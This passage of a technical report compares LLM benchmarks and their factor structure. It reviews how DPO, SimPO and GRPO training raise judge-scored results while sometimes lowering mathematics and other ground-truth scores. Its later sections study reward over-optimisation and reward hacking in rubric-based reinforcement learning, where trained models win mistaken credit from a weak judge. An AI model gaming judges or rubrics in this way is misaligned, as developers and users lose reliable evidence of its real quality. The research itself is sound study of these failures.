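Each of these loadings gives the effect of one factor while the other two stay constant, which is why a loading can exceed 1. It is also why models that are better at agentic work can still tend to score higher on IFBench, despite its loading of −0.13 on the agentic factor. The factors overlap heavily. The physics factor correlates at 0.67 with the agentic factor and 0.72 with the knowledge factor. If the agentic and knowledge factors also correlate at about 0.7, IFBench's total correlation with the agentic factor is −0.13 + 0.86 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.67,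 or about 0.49.

IFBench's position next to GPQA is surprising, because LiveBench's instruction-following scores correlated only weakly with its other categories. One possible reason is that IFBench and GPQA both test a single reply to one prompt, while agentic tasks take many steps. The "knowledge" factor may therefore partly reflect this difference in format. IFBench's position also depends on the method. When Zhu grouped the benchmarks by their correlations instead, GPQA was in a cluster of ten, and IFBench was one of the two benchmarks outside it.

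GDPval is the closest in this set to a benchmark scored by a language model. Its rating comes from head-to-head judgements of models' work, although Zhu describes these as human preferences. It loads on the same factor as Terminal-Bench, which measures whether an agent completes its tasks. Because the two benchmarks are scored differently, the shared factor suggests that the preferences reflect more than presentation, at least on professional tasks, but it is not direct evidence about language-model judges. GDPval's loading is also imprecisely estimated, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.99.

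These data can't show whether judged benchmarks share a style factor of their own. A common factor has to affect at least two tests, and estimating it reliably takes three or more. The set has only one preference-based benchmark, so anything specific to the preferences behind its rating ends up in $e$. The same is true of compliance, which only IFBench tests directly.

The 44 tasks that Maimon and colleagues analysed are more suitable in this respect, because DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers to 19 of them. One of the eight factors is labelled "instruction following and generation", but it is weak evidence for a separate skill. Language models proposed the labels, and one of the factor's strongest tasks had a loading of only 0.33, which means the factor explained 11% of that task's variance.

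Another factor in the same study looks more like an effect of the judge, DeepSeek-R1. Maimon and colleagues call this factor document reading, retrieval and summarisation, and the tasks that load most strongly on it mostly require written answers. Scores on those tasks may therefore be correlated partly because of how DeepSeek-R1 grades written answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since a dialogue task that also required written answers loaded on a different factor. Grading the same answers with a second, unrelated judge would help to show how much of the correlation comes from the judge rather than from a shared ability.

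Differences in difficulty between tests can also create factors. Most models score close to zero on CritPt, so only the strongest ones differ on it. If scores on easy tests level off before scores on hard tests begin to rise, a single ability can look like two. Kearns's three largest factors after the change of scale fit this pattern, because each began to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

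### Why prediction favours more than one factor

Zhu's second test gave a different answer than parallel analysis did. It covered four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench. For each one, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu estimated the factors on one set of models and checked the predictions on others.

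The plain average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The difference in squared error was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did.

The two results are compatible because the analyses have very different thresholds. To pass parallel analysis, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, or 13% of the total variance, but the second eigenvalue was only 7.6% of the total. If GDPval and Terminal-Bench shared 5% of their variance beyond general capability, knowing a model's Terminal-Bench score would slightly improve a prediction of its GDPval score, but such a small overlap between two of the 12 benchmarks would hardly affect the eigenvalues.

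Zhu found that using three factors improved predictions with two kinds of linear regression but made them clearly worse with two methods based on decision trees. The tree methods were less accurate overall and had only 96 configurations to learn from, so the linear results deserve more weight. Still, an improvement that depends on the prediction method is not strong evidence for several distinct capabilities.

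The gain also doesn't show that agentic work is a separate capability. When Zhu predicted scores on one agentic benchmark, the predictors still included the other three, and the improvement was just as large for academic tests. The safest conclusion is that one dimension describes most of the differences between models and a few smaller dimensions describe some of the rest.

More factors don't always help predict human votes either. Across the 13 models that Maimon and colleagues could match with Chatbot Arena, the Arena ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the average of the eight skill scores and about 0.86 with the plain average of the task scores.

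### Why the factor does not predict the effects of training

A general factor summarises how scores vary from model to model, but it doesn't identify a single mechanism inside the models. Krakauer compares this with a long dispute in psychology, where some researchers treat general intelligence as a real mental capacity and others as a by-product of many separate processes that overlap or strengthen one another. Language models could easily have a general factor of the second kind. If each generation has more parameters, better data and more training, many unrelated abilities will improve together and their scores will correlate, even if improving one ability alone wouldn't improve the rest.

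A simple model shows what this means for judged scores. Suppose a judged score $J$ depends on capability $C$, style $S$ and noise, while a ground-truth score $G$ depends only on capability and noise:

$$J = C + S + N_J \qquad G = C + N_G$$

Style stands for everything that the judge rewards and the ground-truth test doesn't measure. It includes padding and flattery, but also real virtues such as a clear explanation. If the parts vary independently across models, the correlation between the two scores is

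$$r = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{N_J}^2)(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_{N_G}^2)}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. The table sets the variances of style and of both kinds of noise to 1 and changes only how much the models differ in capability.

| | Models of every level | Leading models only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of capability | 9 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between $J$ and $G$ | 0.86 | 0.26 |
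| Expected difference in $G$ between two models whose judged scores differ by 2 points | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Change in $G$ when training adds 2 points of style | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 9/√(11 × 10), or about 0.86, in the first column and 0.5/√(2.5 × 1.5), or about 0.26, in the second. The judge and its preferences are the same in both. Across models of every level, capability varies so much that style has little effect on the ranking. Among the leading models, style varies more than capability does, so a higher judged score often reflects only a more appealing style.

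This drop is larger than the standard formula for range restriction predicts. The spread of the ground-truth scores shrinks to 39% of its original size, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.54 for that reduction. The formula assumes that researchers selected language models by their scores on one of the tests, but in this statistical model the selected group is narrower in capability itself, while style and noise vary as much as before.

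Selection can even make the correlation negative. In the example with 23 models, the top 12 were those that human voters ranked highest, and votes depend on both capability and style. A model can enter such a group by being very capable but plain, or less capable but appealing. Capability and style will then tend to be negatively related within the group, even if they are unrelated across all models. This may partly explain why length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of −0.36 with MixEval among those 12, though it could also be due to chance.

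The last two rows of the table show why even a correlation of 0.86 is a poor guide to the effects of training. If two existing models differ by 2 points on the judged benchmark, the higher-scoring one will probably lead by about 1.6 points on the ground-truth test, because most of the gap comes from capability. But if a developer adds 2 points by training a model to write in the style the judge prefers, its ground-truth score does not change.

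Training might also improve capability, in which case both scores would rise. Or it might improve style more than it damages capability. If style rose by 3 points and capability fell by 1, the judged score would rise by 2 and the ground-truth score would fall by 1. All of these outcomes are consistent with the same correlation across existing models, so finding out which one occurs requires experiments that measure both scores before and after training.

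## What fine-tuning for judged scores does to other benchmarks

Several research groups have measured judged and ground-truth scores on the same model before and after training, mostly with open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Judged scores almost always rose, sometimes by a factor of three or more, while knowledge scores hardly changed. School mathematics scores fell by as much as 26 points in some experiments and rose in others, occasionally even when the starting model and training data were the same.

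### Imitation models and LIMIT

The first warning came from imitation models, which are fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) recount in *LIMIT* that Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT conversations earlier that year. The models' conversational style improved, but their scores on factual tests such as MMLU did not. Training on imitation data that resembled one of the factual tests did raise the score on that test, so the problem was what the conversations covered, not imitation itself.

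Jha and colleagues then compared two kinds of training data, LIMA and Instruct, on two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. LIMA has 1,000 open-ended questions with long, carefully selected answers. Instruct has more than 56,000 examples, mostly short answers to factual questions and to questions about a supplied passage. The researchers scored the resulting models on 34 ground-truth benchmarks and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 300 open-ended prompts.

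For the larger model, Instruct training gave better ground-truth results than LIMA training, especially in reading comprehension, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-trained version's answers in 60.7% of comparisons. With the smaller model, LIMA won 54.7% of comparisons, which could be chance with 300 prompts. LIMA training tended to produce longer answers with more bullet points. Jha and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have preferred these answers because they were longer, but they didn't analyse length.

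The number of examples mattered little. A random 1,000 of the Instruct examples gave the larger model about the same ground-truth average as the full set. When Jha and colleagues combined those 1,000 with LIMA's 1,000, the ground-truth average stayed close to that of full Instruct training, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the LIMA model 46.7% of the time, or roughly half. A model could therefore do well on both kinds of test if its training data covered both.

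### SOS-Bench and the effect of more data

Feuer and colleagues reached a different conclusion about size. To measure progress without a judge, they built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions in total. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

The world knowledge score also covers mathematics, code and reasoning. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supply 83% of its questions. The instruction-following score measures compliance, using IFEval and the instruction-following part of LiveBench. It has only 740 prompts, so its margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with half a point for the world knowledge score.

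Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on datasets of very different sizes. Versions fine-tuned on larger datasets tended to score higher on all three measures, especially compliance, but not on Arena-Hard-Auto. The version fine-tuned on the Tulu mixture (330,000 examples) scored 43.8 on compliance and 4.3 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while the version fine-tuned on Magpie (450,000 examples) scored 36.6 and 18.0. Magpie's developers generated its examples by prompting a preference-trained model, so a model fine-tuned on them is a kind of imitation model. The Magpie version shows the same pattern that Gudibande and colleagues found.

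The variety of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. Fine-tuning on 2.83 million examples from Replete Coder, a programming dataset, gave a score of 5.3 on coding tests, while four million examples from Bagel, a general dataset, gave 18.6. The Bagel model had also gone through preference optimisation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Feuer and colleagues' findings on dataset size may conflict less with *LIMIT* than they appear to. A random 1,000 examples from a varied dataset keep much of its variety, and *LIMIT* didn't test compliance, where Feuer and colleagues found the largest effect. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, a 2026 comparison of data-selection methods, is consistent with this, since IFEval was the benchmark where smaller selected datasets didn't help. Models may need more examples to learn compliance because there are so many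 kinds of constraint.

### How DPO and SimPO work

Preference optimisation usually follows supervised fine-tuning and has a much larger effect on judged scores. In most of the experiments, the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had scored several answers. Versions of GPT-4 often judged the benchmarks too, so the training preferences and the benchmark scores often came from closely related models.

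DPO minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. The answer's probability is $\pi_\theta$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, with $\Delta_w$ for the chosen answer and $\Delta_l$ for the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's.

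Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The value inside $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The chosen answer now has 1/148 of its original probability, and the lost probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

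Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant without the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big], \qquad a = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$, to get an average per token, $a$, and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a margin, $\gamma$. If $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1, the chosen answer's average must be more than 0.5 above the rejected answer's for $\sigma$ to exceed one half.

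Meng and colleagues wanted the training objective to match how a model generates text, which is from its own probabilities and not from a comparison with an older copy. After DPO training, the model still gave the rejected answer a higher average probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. When they removed the division by length from SimPO, the Mistral 7B model trained with it wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

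### Scores before and after DPO

Researchers call a loss of general ability caused by this kind of training an alignment tax, where "alignment" means making a model behave as people intend. Feuer and colleagues looked for such a loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on three datasets and then applying DPO with UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Compliance | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
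|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

With Magpie, the Arena-Hard score more than doubled while knowledge fell by 1.8 points. Someone who saw only the judged score would think the model had improved enormously. But the knowledge loss is small, and Feuer and colleagues go beyond the evidence in the table when they call it a trade of knowledge for compliance, because all three changes in compliance are well inside the margin of error and one is negative.

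Knowledge scores fell by more than the margin of error, but that margin accounts only for the choice of questions, not for differences between training runs. Those differences can be considerable. For example, two models that different groups had fine-tuned on UltraChat averaged 18.5 and 14.1 on LiveBench. Still, knowledge scores fell with all three datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

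The UltraChat row needs some caution, because another table in the same paper gives different numbers. There, the Arena-Hard score before DPO is 4.4 instead of 9.2, which would double the gain. The safety score after DPO is 46.8 instead of 48.5, which would turn a small rise into a fall.

### Knowledge, common sense and arithmetic

Meng and colleagues published a more detailed set of before-and-after scores. They started from two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The "Base" versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and the "Instruct" versions were the assistants that Mistral and Meta had released. Meng's team had each Instruct model write five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. The table gives their results for Llama 3.

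| Benchmark | Base: before | DPO | SimPO | Instruct: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 64.9 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 60.2 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 81.4 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
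| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

With these two methods, MMLU scores barely changed, falling by at most 1.6 points across all four starting points. ARC and TruthfulQA scores mostly improved. Meng and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback contains prompts similar to those tests, which would mean that training on them partly explains the gains.

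The clearest exception is GSM8K, where the Instruct version lost about 19 points with DPO and 18 with SimPO, far more than chance could explain. An average over the tests can hide such a loss. For the Base version trained with DPO, the average of six ground-truth tests rose from 62.3 to 63.5 because TruthfulQA gained slightly more than GSM8K lost.

Meng and colleagues also tested seven other preference optimisation methods, so their results can be used to test whether the methods with the highest judged scores also lower other benchmark scores the most. The following rank correlations between length-controlled AlpacaEval and GSM8K scores across the nine methods were calculated for this report from their published scores.

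| Starting model | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | −0.85 |
| Llama 3 Base | −0.73 |
| Mistral Instruct | −0.46 |
| Mistral Base | −0.25 |

With nine methods, only the first two correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but all four are negative. Across the 23 existing models in the earlier worked example, the same version of AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.52 with MixEval. The correlation can therefore change sign when comparing ways of training one model instead of different models. Feuer and colleagues' comparison of five methods shows a similar pattern. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the lowest knowledge score (21.3), while ORPO had the highest knowledge score (23.6) and the second-lowest Arena-Hard score (11.5).

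### The same training, measured again

Two later studies make the GSM8K losses look less certain. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both reported results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in GSM8K score, in points, that each reported.

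| Training | Meng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, DPO | −6.4 | −10.3 | −5.0 |
| Mistral Base, SimPO | −5.9 | −8.4 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3 Base, DPO | −7.7 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3 Base, SimPO | −14.8 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Mistral got worse in every case. For Llama 3 with DPO, one group found a clear loss and the other two found gains. All three groups started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which Meng and colleagues had released, but they measured its GSM8K score before preference optimisation as 46.3, 50.6 and 50.8. This gap of more than four points must come from the testing procedure, such as the software version or the layout of the prompt, and many of the reported effects of training are no larger.

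Gao and colleagues also trained two newer models on the same data. With DPO, GSM8K scores rose from 81.4 to 82.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 41.9 to 44.4 for Gemma 2 9B. SimPO raised both scores too. MMLU didn't fall on either model, and the average of the six ground-truth tests rose on all four models with both methods. These results show hardly any alignment tax, except on Mistral.

Gao and colleagues' own method, Selective DPO, produced the most extreme case. It trains six models on halves of the preference data and uses them to find the pairs that are hardest to learn. It then drops the hardest half and applies DPO to the rest, from easiest to hardest. On Mistral, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score to 27.1, compared with 15.1 for ordinary DPO, but GSM8K fell from 40.7 to 14.5. Mathematics problems are often among the pairs the method drops. When Gao and colleagues kept 60%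 of the pairs instead of 50%, the GSM8K score rose to 28.6.

Xiao and colleagues designed POET to raise judged scores without increasing the alignment tax. It cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training, which puts more weight on how an answer begins. With DPO on Mistral, POET raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.9 to 24.7 and the average of the ground-truth tests from 59.8 to 61.4. (Xiao and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 as the judge, so their AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with the others.) A better method can therefore improve both scores, despite the negative correlation across training methods.

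The clearest loss in their results came when they applied DPO to the released assistant version of Gemma 2 9B, which was already a good model. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 52.6 to 78.4, but its ground-truth average fell from 68.8 to 64.3. SimPO lowered the average to 63.6.

Meng and colleagues had trained the same Gemma assistant with SimPO in 2024, and its official AlpacaEval score rose from 51.1 to 72.4, well above the 55.0 of the much larger GPT-4 Turbo. It also rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. So users liked the retrained model better too, though the improvement was much less dramatic than in the judge's scores. If its ground-truth scores fell as they did in the later replication, the users' votes didn't reflect the drop.

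### The best checkpoint depends on the score

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, tested whether the checkpoint with the best win rate also has the best accuracy. They trained four models for five passes through the data at three settings of $\beta$. For each checkpoint, they measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and a length-controlled win rate against the model's starting version, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The table shows their results for DPO.

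| Model size | Most accurate checkpoint: accuracy, win rate | Checkpoint with best win rate: accuracy, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 33.1, 6.2 | 32.8, 16.3 |
| 360 million | 36.6, 57.1 | 35.0, 71.8 |
| 1 billion | 47.7, 46.6 | 43.7, 51.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.2, 64.0 | 57.4, 64.5 |

For the largest model, choosing the checkpoint by win rate instead of accuracy would gain half a point of win rate and lose almost two points of accuracy. The two scores peak at different times, so a developer who tracks only a judged score can pass over a better checkpoint. The differences between the two columns don't show that training reduced accuracy, because the first column contains the highest accuracy of any checkpoint and the second can only be equal or lower.

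Najafi and Fyshe's method, MMPO, trains on the combined likelihood of both answers in a pair, weighted towards the chosen one. It narrowed the accuracy gap on the 360-million and one-billion-parameter models and was about equal to DPO on the largest. It also gave much higher win rates on the smallest model, where the DPO-trained version won only 6% of judged comparisons against its own starting version. One DPO run on the one-billion-parameter model began with a win rate of about 45% and ended at 12%. Training for too long, or with badly chosen settings, can therefore lower the judged score as well.

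### What could explain the losses

The model probably doesn't forget much factual knowledge during fine-tuning, since its MMLU score stays within a point or two of where it was. It may forget how to solve mathematics problems, or the change may be milder, so that it can still solve them but no longer does when the test presents them in its usual way.

Part of the drop on Mistral is of that milder kind. GSM8K's scoring program looks for the final number after a particular marker. Gao and colleagues found that the Selective DPO model often gave the right number in a conversational sentence instead, and the program marked those answers wrong. The paper doesn't report how many there were, so the size of this effect is unknown. Rescoring the saved answers with a program that accepts the number in any form would show how large it is with little effort.

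Answer formatting can't explain all of the decline. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests that requires the model to write out an answer. On the other five, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed options. When DPO lowered the Gemma assistant's average by 4.5 points, the six scores fell by a total of 27 points, and GSM8K accounted for only seven of them. The other 20 may reflect a real loss of ability, or the assistant may have become more dependent on a chat-style prompt that the tests didn't supply.

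A third explanation is that DPO and SimPO do nothing to keep good answers likely. This matters most in mathematics, where the chosen and rejected answers may be almost identical. Meng and colleagues give the example of "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", which share every token but one, so training that makes the second less likely can easily make the first less likely too. They cite earlier work that fixed the problem by adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to keep the chosen answer likely.

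Their data allow a rough test of this idea, because four of the nine methods they compared (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include such a term and the other five don't.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | Average with the term | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 | 66.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.3 | 47.5 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Base | 28.1 | 28.4 | 25.5 |

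For both versions of Llama 3, every method with the term scored higher on GSM8K than every method without it. For Mistral, the term made little difference on average, and one of the four methods with it reduced the Base version's score to 4.8. A frozen reference model isn't enough to protect the score, since DPO has one and did no better than SimPO on Llama 3 Instruct.

But the methods with the term also raised the judged score less. Llama 3 Instruct started at 26.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and averaged 28.9 after training with these methods, compared with 39.0 with the others. The methods with the term may have preserved the model's mathematical ability mainly by changing the model less. Testing this would require training with and without the term until both models reached the same judged score, then comparing their GSM8K scores.

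Feuer and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues (2022) reported an alignment tax only for small models. But model size can't explain why Mistral and Qwen responded so differently to the same data, since both have about seven billion parameters. A more likely reason is that Qwen was far better at mathematics to begin with, scoring 81 on GSM8K against Mistral's 41, so its ability may have been harder to disturb.

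The shared dataset can't be the whole cause either, because UltraFeedback harmed some models' mathematics and not others'. How the pairs are labelled may also matter. In Meng and colleagues' main experiment, where a weak ranking model chose between the answers, Llama 3 Instruct lost 19 points on GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, and its GSM8K score rose from 75.9 to 77.4. However, the two groups reported different starting scores for the model, which means their testing procedures differed, so better labels are only a plausible explanation for the improvement.

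### Large models and mixed data

None of these preference-optimisation experiments measured ground-truth scores on a model with more than nine billion parameters, and nearly all the training data came from one set of chat prompts. Leading developers train far larger models and usually mix chat data with mathematics, code and other tasks. The drops in score reported for Mistral and Llama 3 are therefore weak evidence about 2026 models.

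Some results suggest that losses would be smaller under those conditions. In *LIMIT*, adding examples of the missing kind was enough for models to do well on both kinds of test, even at 30 billion parameters, though only in supervised fine-tuning. Selective DPO's mathematics score doubled when Gao and colleagues put back a tenth of the preference data. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the two newer base models they trained, lost nothing on GSM8K with ordinary DPO or SimPO, even without extra mathematics data. However, the Gemma assistant lost the most on the multiple-choice tests, and it is the most similar to a finished commercial model because it had already gone through its developer's full training.

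A developer can check whether fine-tuning that raised a judged score also lowered other scores by running the other benchmarks on the same checkpoint, with prompts in the format the model was trained on and a scoring program that accepts correct answers in any reasonable form. The average score isn't enough, because it rose in several of the experiments in which mathematics got worse.

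## Reinforcement learning with judges, rule checks or correct answers as the reward

DPO and SimPO train a model on answers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers during training. The choice of reward matters more here because the model can find ways to earn it that were not in the data. Training with judges' grades, rule checks or correct answers as the reward tends to raise the rewarded score, but the effects on other scores are less predictable.

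Most of the experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method compares their rewards $R_i$ with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose three of four answers get a reward of 0.8, and the fourth gets 0.9 because the judge wrongly credits it with an extra point. The fourth answer's $A_i$ is 1.73. It would also be 1.73 if that answer were far better than the rest and got 0.8 while the others got 0.4. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the gap, so once a model's answers are all about equally good, a judge's small mistakes can determine which ones training makes more likely.

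### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises an imperfect reward too strongly. Human ratings of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true or "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one and tracked how the gold reward changed.

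They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is the average log of how much more likely the trained model's answers have become since training began. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold reward first rises and then falls, with its peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, drops to 0.98 at a distance of 5 and is back to zero at 7.4. The score from the smaller reward model keeps climbing long after the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

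A larger reward model delays the fall. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the models grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to a distance of 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in the 2022 experiments it had the same effect as stopping early.

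Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They chose the formula for that case, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted results for values up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed a normal distribution, each extra point of score would bring on average

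$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. That fraction is never negative, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not drop. A drop requires something more, for example features that earn reward and make answers worse.

The gold reward was itself a model's score, so the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates as the gold reward and found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

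### Training against a rubric

Rubrics are now a common source of reward for open-ended tasks. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Splitting quality into concrete criteria might make the reward harder to exploit.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a second run on science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak. Consistently stricter grading by Claude could explain its lower scores but not their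 decline.

To address this, they randomly dropped some criteria from the reward at each step, so that no criterion was a permanent target. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B model.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in ordinary training | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| Average over steps 400–600, ordinary training | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Average over steps 400–600, about half the criteria dropped | 30.1 | 57.4 |

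This helps, but on science questions the score still fell by 16 points after its peak. Stopping ordinary training at the peak would have given a better model than either long run. Knowing when to stop is difficult because GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show the decline, and Claude cost about 20 times as much to run. But a developer needs to run Claude only at occasional checkpoints, as Yang and colleagues did.

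Using a better judge during training also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of each. At each training checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

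| Judge supplying the reward | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that is right about four criteria in five on ordinary answers was wrong about most of the credits it newly gave. This makes sense because training favours any answer that earns credit, including credit the judge gives by mistake. Agreement measured on a fixed set of answers before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be as a reward.

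Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Judges in the MCJudgeBench tests had similar trouble with partly met constraints.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. If training is working, this probability should rise. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score was still at or near its highest when training ended.

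### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. The panel's three judges compared a model before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows how their ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

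| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

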